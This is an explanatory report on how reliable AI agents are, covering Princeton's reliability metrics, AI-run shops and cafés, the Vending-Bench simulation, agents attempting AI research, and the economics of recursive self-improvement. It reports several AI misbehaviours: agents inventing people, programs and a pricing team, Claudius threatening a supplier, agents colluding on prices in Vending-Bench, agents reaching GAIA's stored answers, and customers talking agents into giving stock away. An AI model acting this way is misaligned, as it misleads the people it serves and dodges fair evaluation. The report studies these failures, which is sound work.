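Suppose model A always solves the same half of a set of tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Both have a success rate of 50%. But if each model tries every task five times, A succeeds all five times on half the tasks, and B on only about 3% of them (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031).

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a model solves a particular task with probability p, then for that task

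pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the model's overall score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, A scores 50% on both measures. B scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

Which model is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the answers. With a perfect checker such as Lean, B is far better, because it gets 97% of the tasks right at least once in five attempts. Without a checker, A is better, because an employer can find out by trial which half of the work it can do and give it only that half, while B has no half that it can do reliably.

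Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference between A and B with *outcome consistency*:

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Over many runs, A would score 1 and B would score 0. Princeton used five runs, which can't split evenly, so B would average 0.2 in its tests. All the published scores are therefore slightly too high.

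Scores from the first version of the study, by contrast, are too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the current results, explains that the original calculation mixed two ways of computing variance and gave zero to every task that an agent solved only some of the time. An agent that solved a task four times out of five got 0 for it instead of 0.36. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

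### Twelve measures from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power require more than a good average success rate. American regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and aircraft sensors to keep working in turbulence and extreme temperatures. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor might fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues turn these concerns into four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

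| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of its length |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the average |
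| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults ÷ success rate without them, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with data formats and tool names changed |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with the instructions reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
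| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, over tasks that had any |

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and states 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30% that need checking. Its discrimination score would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Another agent might state 95% confidence in all its successes and 85% in all its failures. It is badly overconfident, but a supervisor who noticed the pattern could catch every failure.

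The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a medium violation in one in ten conversations scores 0.95, which makes it seem much safer than it is. Overall reliability is the average of the other three dimensions, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because a rare disaster would hardly change it.

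### An airline's help desk and 165 questions

The study uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps to a short answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works on an airline's help desk. A simulated customer might ask to change a flight, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy while it looks up and alters bookings. The agent succeeds only if the final database is exactly correct.

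τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench mentions answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights when the policy forbade it. The study uses the remaining 26, so a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of a model's score.

Each agent did every task five times. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and the researchers switched this off where they could. Even then, slight differences in rounding on busy servers can make two runs differ. Six of the 15 models reason at length before answering and don't let users turn off the randomness, so they ran on their usual settings. Five of those six date from 2025 or 2026, which makes the comparison of consistency over time a little unfair to newer models.

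GAIA's answers were too easy to find. The agents could open the folder where the test software kept them, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results. They also added a missing component whose absence, rather than any lack of ability in the models, had made the agents fail every task with an Excel file.

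The study tests only one scaffold per benchmark, and another could change the results a lot. *HAL*, a leaderboard run by the same Princeton group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a different benchmark, CORE-Bench, when it used Anthropic's own Claude Code scaffold. A scaffold that made an agent check its bookings before confirming them might well improve its consistency too.

### From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5

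The study covers 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). In late November the tracker still listed the same 15, so it had no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini Neon or Claude Fable 5.2. The next table compares Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-5.5 (April 2026), using the tracker's averages over the two benchmarks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
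| **Consistency** | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| **Predictability** | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| **Robustness** | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| **Safety** | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| **Overall reliability** | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The rise from 0.69 to 0.84 closes about half the gap to a perfect score, so whether it is small is partly a matter of judgment. Nine-tenths of the rise comes from predictability and none from consistency. The highest overall score among the 15 agents was 0.87.

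### Consistent failure counts as consistency

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency as 0.84, the same as that of the most accurate agent on the list. But Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, while the other agent answered 79.2% correctly. The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so an agent that gets nearly everything wrong can easily score high.

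A more useful number for an employer is the chance that an agent will succeed at a task again after succeeding once. The published scores allow a rough estimate. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs have different results is (1 − C) × 5/8, and the chance that both succeed is the accuracy minus half that figure. For both agents with a C of 0.84, two runs differ 10% of the time. But after one success, the more accurate agent succeeds again about 94% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku only about 61%.

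By this measure newer agents are much more dependable than the flat consistency scores suggest, but not dependable enough to be trusted with a task after one successful trial, which is how many people would test them. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA with an accuracy of 62.8%, so two runs of the same task differ in outcome about a quarter of the time, and it repeats a success about 80% of the time. If an employer tried it once on each task and kept it on the ones it got right, it would fail about a fifth of those tasks on the next attempt.

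Agents also vary in how they work. They tend to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. GPT-5.5's resource score on GAIA is 0.61, which means the cost of doing the same task typically varied by about half its average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

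### Broken tools and reworded requests

The agents coped very well with broken tools, and most scored close to 1. But the test seems to have been fairly easy. The researchers introduced faults, such as timeouts and error messages, into 20% of tool calls. In their published outline of the code, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error to the agent. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would still fail after the retries. Changes to the data, such as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00, also made little difference.

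Rewording the request often mattered more. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried person, so that a formal question became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". The agent with the best overall score on GAIA kept only 77% of its success rate, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. Some rewritten tasks may have lost a detail, since the only filter the paper describes removes leftover formatting and very short versions. Still, customers write this way, so an agent that needs carefully worded requests also needs a person to write them.

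### Confidence and broken rules

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Older models tended to be confident about everything. Newer ones, particularly Claude models, gave ratings that matched their success rates much better. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Models have improved less at telling which of their answers are wrong. On GAIA, discrimination was 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.76 for GPT-5.5. On τ-bench, the paper's main text reports a general improvement, and the tracker's averages imply a score of about 0.72 for GPT-5.5, against 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is worse than chance. But beside its graphs, the paper says that most models' confidence on τ-bench carried no information about correctness, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. Neither reading is secure, because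 there were only 26 tasks and the best models failed few of them.

Rule-following has improved most clearly. The rules in τ-bench forbid, for example, changing a booking without the customer's consent, skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page implies that the model broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. The figure for GPT-5.5 is about 7%. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. The remaining violations are hardly any milder, with an average harm score across both benchmarks of 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and 0.40 for Claude 3 Haiku.

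GPT-4o also judged whether an agent had broken a rule. It may have been too lenient with the newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was, and Rabanser and colleagues list AI judging among the study's limitations. The fall from 64% to 7% is too large for leniency alone to explain, but the 7% could easily be too low.

### Whether enough capability would solve the problem

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. Perfect accuracy would remove this difference, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument that greater accuracy will bring reliability for a perfect agent, but consider it "practically vacuous" for any other. Current agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

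Capability helps more than this reply implies, even before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's overall success rate is a, its outcome consistency over many runs can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50% and 0.18 at GPT-5.5's 71%, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The point about harder benchmarks is also weak for an employer, because a new benchmark doesn't make the employer's invoices harder to process.

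The reply is much stronger for the other dimensions. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination or low harm severity. An agent that is right 99% of the time can be just as confident when it is wrong, and its errors may be misspelt names or payments to thieves. It may also have reached 99% only on neatly worded requests. More capable models may also be better in these respects, but someone has to test that.

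### Assisting a person and replacing one

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does on its own. When it assists a person, that person reviews its work before anything happens, so an inconsistent suggestion is only annoying. They think this is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their faults. When the agent replaces the person, its output becomes the final action without that review.

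A case involving a chatbot on Air Canada's website illustrates the difference. A customer asked about discounts for funeral travel, and the chatbot told him he could claim one after his trip. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked its answer. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If an employee had seen the chatbot's answer as a draft, they might have corrected it in a few seconds.

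The same model can assist a worker or act on its own. For example, it can prepare refunds for a clerk to approve, or issue them itself. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency can be an advantage in an assistant, since people who use one to brainstorm want different ideas each time.

A company could also let the agent handle the cases in which it is most confident and send the rest to staff. How well this works depends on discrimination. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench, so the agent fails about one task in five. If the airline let it handle only the more confident half of the requests, it would still get about one in ten of those wrong, and staff would have to handle the other half. This estimate uses the more favourable discrimination score of 0.72 and assumes that the agent's confidence in successes and in failures follows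 two bell curves of equal width.

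## AI agents running a shop

Each task in Princeton's tests started afresh, so a mistake in one couldn't affect the next. In a job, a shopkeeper who makes a silly promise on Monday still has to deal with it on Friday. Since 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have put agents in charge of small shops for weeks or months at a time. The agents have become much better at buying and selling, but they still depend on people to get them out of trouble.

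### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The first shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and chatted on the messaging service Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Staff at Andon Labs filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails.

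Claudius did some of this well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and took up a customer's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order. But when someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which employees could get for free from a fridge next to the shop. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, and the cubes caused the steepest drop in the shop's value.

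Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, it agreed that this was a problem and said it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius would have passed a test that asked it to explain what was wrong with the discount, but it failed at the job, which required it to stop giving the discount.

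### Losing the thread

Claudius couldn't consider weeks of messages at once, so it had a tool for keeping notes, but notes help only if the agent checks them at the right moment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives this as one reason its agents gave customers false information about their orders: either the correct information was no longer in the text the model could see, or the model didn't use the tool that would have checked it.

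Other false statements are harder to explain as forgetting. An agent running on GPT-5 described in detail a program it said it had used to fill an Amazon shopping cart, and when challenged it supplied the program's name and settings, but the program did not exist. Another model, asked who made sure that prices were fair, invented a four-person pricing team and then named its members.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only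 after writing a note about an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. One plausible reason it lasted so long is that an agent's own messages become part of what it reads next, so one false statement can serve as evidence for another. Andon Labs similarly saw its agents' messages grow more and more grandiose as the agents wrote to themselves and each other. After about half an hour without a reply from Andon Labs about some refunds, one agent was writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filling its task list with meaningless entries. A ten-minute test would be unlikely to reveal these problems.

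By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the staff regularly intervened.

### What improved the vending business

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business that December. It had machines in San Francisco, New York and London and rarely had a week in which it lost money, although Anthropic doesn't give a total profit. Many things had changed since the first report.

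| Change | Kind | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5, instead of 3.7 | Model | None reported separately |
| Compulsory check of price and delivery time before answering a request | Procedure | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| Purchase cost always visible in the stock list | Tool | Less risk of selling at a loss |
| Links for taking payment before ordering | Tool | Less risk of customers not paying |
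| "Seymour Cash", an agent acting as chief executive | Supervision | Discounts down about 80%, but refunds tripled |
| "Clothius", an agent for T-shirts and other custom goods | Division of labour | Many profitable products |
| Laser etching machine, bought by Andon Labs | People | Easier to make money on some tungsten cubes |
| Customers tired of asking for discounts | People | Fewer bad deals |

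Anthropic made these changes while the business was running and didn't test each one separately, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from the better model. The case for crediting the procedures is strongest, because Claudius could already search for prices in the first phase and often didn't. Requiring it to search before quoting a price prevented one of its most expensive mistakes. An employer could set similar rules for almost any model, but only against mistakes she has already seen or can foresee.

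Supervision by another agent was disappointing. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also doubled the number of store credits, which, like refunds, cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing business. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Seymour Cash, and points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. Similarly, the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index struggled with the same software as the models it was judging.

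Besides stacking shelves, people still saw every purchase before it was paid for, because Claudius was deliberately given no way to pay suppliers. Staff also had to step in when some of the agents' dealings with customers went wrong.

### Customers who try to cheat

The worst deal in Andon Labs' report began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour with everything at $1. A customer asked whether this included a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent said yes. It then agreed to sell another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Filling the happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 and brought in $40. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned whether it could afford the deals, and it eventually cancelled orders.

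Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame the way developers train these models to please the people they talk to, because a shopkeeper often has to disappoint customers. Better instructions reduced the discounts in the second phase, but employees found other approaches. Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire him as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, based on a colleague's unsupported claim about how people had voted.

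Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* attack both versions of the system. One agent ran their kiosk and another acted as chief executive, with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, the system bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists also persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

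A business open to the public can't choose its customers, so some may try to cheat an AI agent running a shop, though most will be more honest than a newsroom trying to break a vending machine. If an agent resists 99% of attempts to cheat it and faces three a day, the chance that at least one succeeds over 30 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The true chance may well be higher, because a customer who finds a working trick can repeat it and tell friends. Limiting how much the agent can give away without approval would help more than raising the 99% slightly, because it would cap the loss from each successful attempt.

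### Luna's shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in an expensive part of San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, including candles, games and books about AI, and hired two employees. Fortune (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' shops and cafés a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes this as having no human decision-makers.

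The founders admired Luna's employee handbook but were not impressed by the agent's memory. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Luna also mixed up the work schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to a Ukrainian news site's summary of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In September an SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and only $60,000 left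 of the $100,000. Sales didn't come close to covering the cost of running the AI. Five months' rent alone would be $37,500, so the $40,000 fall probably leaves out some costs, such as wages, and understates the loss.

In August Andon Labs dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after reviewing a recommendation from Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

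People noticed the problem, reminded Luna of its policy, asked the question and approved the answer. This oversight is reasonable, because Andon Labs legally employs the staff and doesn't want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. But it makes the dismissal weak evidence of whether Luna could manage people without help. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called it a decent manager, particularly when staff needed time off.

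Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they want to find out what agents can't yet do. The shop could serve both purposes, and the company has so far been fairly open about Luna's mistakes. But it now offers Pion, a platform for running other companies with agents, so it has a growing interest in making these experiments look good.

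### Mona's café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it. If both payments are part of the $4,000, they make up nearly a third of it, and a café can't count on selling pastry names regularly.

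Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that sales had reached $5,700 by May, but less than $5,000 remained of the original budget, which PC Gamer puts at a little over $21,000. If the budget also paid the $13,000 deposit on the lease, the café's losses are smaller than they look, because Andon Labs would presumably get the deposit back.

Mona made purchasing mistakes that any barista would have noticed. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid fresh ones spoiling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of these orders, which the baristas put on display as a "Hall of Shame". On some days Mona failed to order bread, so there were no sandwiches.

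Neither business had a human manager to compare it with. Many people would lose money on a gift shop in San Francisco, especially in the first few months, so the losses alone don't prove that an agent is worse than a person. The forgotten policy and the missing bread are better evidence. Axel Backlund, the other founder, says Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff as separate tasks, but may lack the strategic ability to turn them into a profitable business.

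### A year of selling snacks in simulation

Andon Labs' simulated version, Vending-Bench, came before the real machines. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, though that figure isn't based on results from human players.

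In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored $7,524, the third-best of the 35 results Doroshenko lists in his newsletter. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in August, about 18% of the estimate for a human. The two results may not be comparable, because Opus 5 was competing against vending machines run by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Both results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini Neon and Claude Fable 5.2.

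The three competing models could e-mail each other under false names, and soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Claudius did almost the opposite in the office, giving things away to anyone who asked nicely. Newer models may be tougher, but the situations also differ. The simulation's instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and its rivals are businesses, while Claudius dealt with friendly colleagues who wanted a bargain. A model could therefore do well in the simulation and still be easy to talk into giving things away in an office.

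The simulated score also counts a dollar from price-fixing the same as a dollar from choosing better snacks. A real shopkeeper who agreed a minimum price with her competitors could go to prison, and her employer would also be held responsible. The simulation is still the better way to compare models, because every model runs the same simulated year and can repeat it five times. But a simulated vending machine has no clerk who keeps turning up late, so Andon Labs could not have predicted from even a perfect score that Luna would forget its own attendance policy.

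## AI systems doing AI research

Research is the hardest office job on which anyone has tested AI agents so far. A researcher may work for months before she discovers that she asked the wrong question, and nobody can fully specify her task in advance, because working out what to do is much of the job. How soon AI can do AI research also affects forecasts for every other job, since the forecasts that predict the fastest progress assume that AI will soon take over the work of improving AI.

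### Two questions without published answers

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small language model. Agents have beaten experts at several such tasks, but a researcher also has to decide which number is worth improving. A few developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and some were accepted. These acceptances are weak evidence of research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Acceptance also depends heavily on chance. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

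In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked one of the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewer had already spent months on the question.

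They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and required a way to detect when the data had changed in kind, such as when a hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running costs, a separate budget for processors, and access to the web.

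The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People still had to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents were also honest, and dropped their most attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

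The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments and methods in the first paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers objected to small or artificial data and found the writing nearly impossible to understand.

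The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak experiments, and defended that negative result for the rest of the week. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

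The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Claudius, the office shopkeeper, also agreed that its discount made no sense but kept offering it. In both cases the model could recognise the problem when asked about it, but did not change what it was doing.

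Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the scores were so low that a mild bias wouldn't change the verdict. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing.

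The study's age is a bigger limitation. It predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better, and the team couldn't properly test even Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research. But METR found in November that its staff had no use for any of the AI tests that models designed, which suggests that the weakness in judgement hasn't gone away.

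### What the laboratories report

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as AI that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI later reported that by October agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length. If half of those successes still needed help, agents completed fewer than one in five tasks without it. Many human interns would do no better, so the name seems fair, but the agents, like interns, still need supervision.

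OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents constantly. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices customers pay. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue, the part of the work that went wrong in the shadow evaluations.

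Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or 4 and none was at level 5.

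Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal messages and other records. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, so Anthropic's 26% could easily be too high. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise in six months. But Anthropic's index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the quarter of tasks that Claude leads are the quick ones, research will hardly speed up.

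Human supervision is also decreasing. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screens every action before an agent takes it. According to Mint, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and people see about 50 of them.

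### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The modern version starts with more ordinary machines:

1. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, meaning methods that need less computing power to reach a given level of ability.
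2. With better algorithms, the same chips produce a more capable model.
3. The more capable model is better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Each step is plausible, but together they don't guarantee an explosion. Good ideas tend to become harder to find, and if each improvement makes the next one only slightly easier to reach, the process fizzles out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when nobody adds researchers or chips. Their condition can be written as

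r × c × e > 1

The return on research, r, is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. The estimate for r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms on capability, c, is measured in points on Epoch's index. It is about 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds roughly 0.6 of a point. The third variable, e, is the proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings, and it is the hardest to measure. For the product of r, c and e to exceed 1, e must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

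To estimate the actual value of e, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's model did then. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough".

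A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. With e at 9%, the product is about 0.56. If people improve the algorithms by 1%, AI's contribution adds another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%, more than twice the original gain. But progress would not keep accelerating without more people or chips.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If ten is used and everything else stays the same, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate of e. However, 9% is probably too high, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, e is only about 4%, below both thresholds.

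### Chips, experiments and other limits

The calculation also assumes that nothing else holds research back. If AI did 80% of the work instantly but the remaining 20% took as long as before, research would be at most five times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Experiments may be harder to speed up than reviews. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. A thousand AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. They could get more out of the chips by choosing better experiments, but the agents in the shadow evaluations chose experiments badly. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

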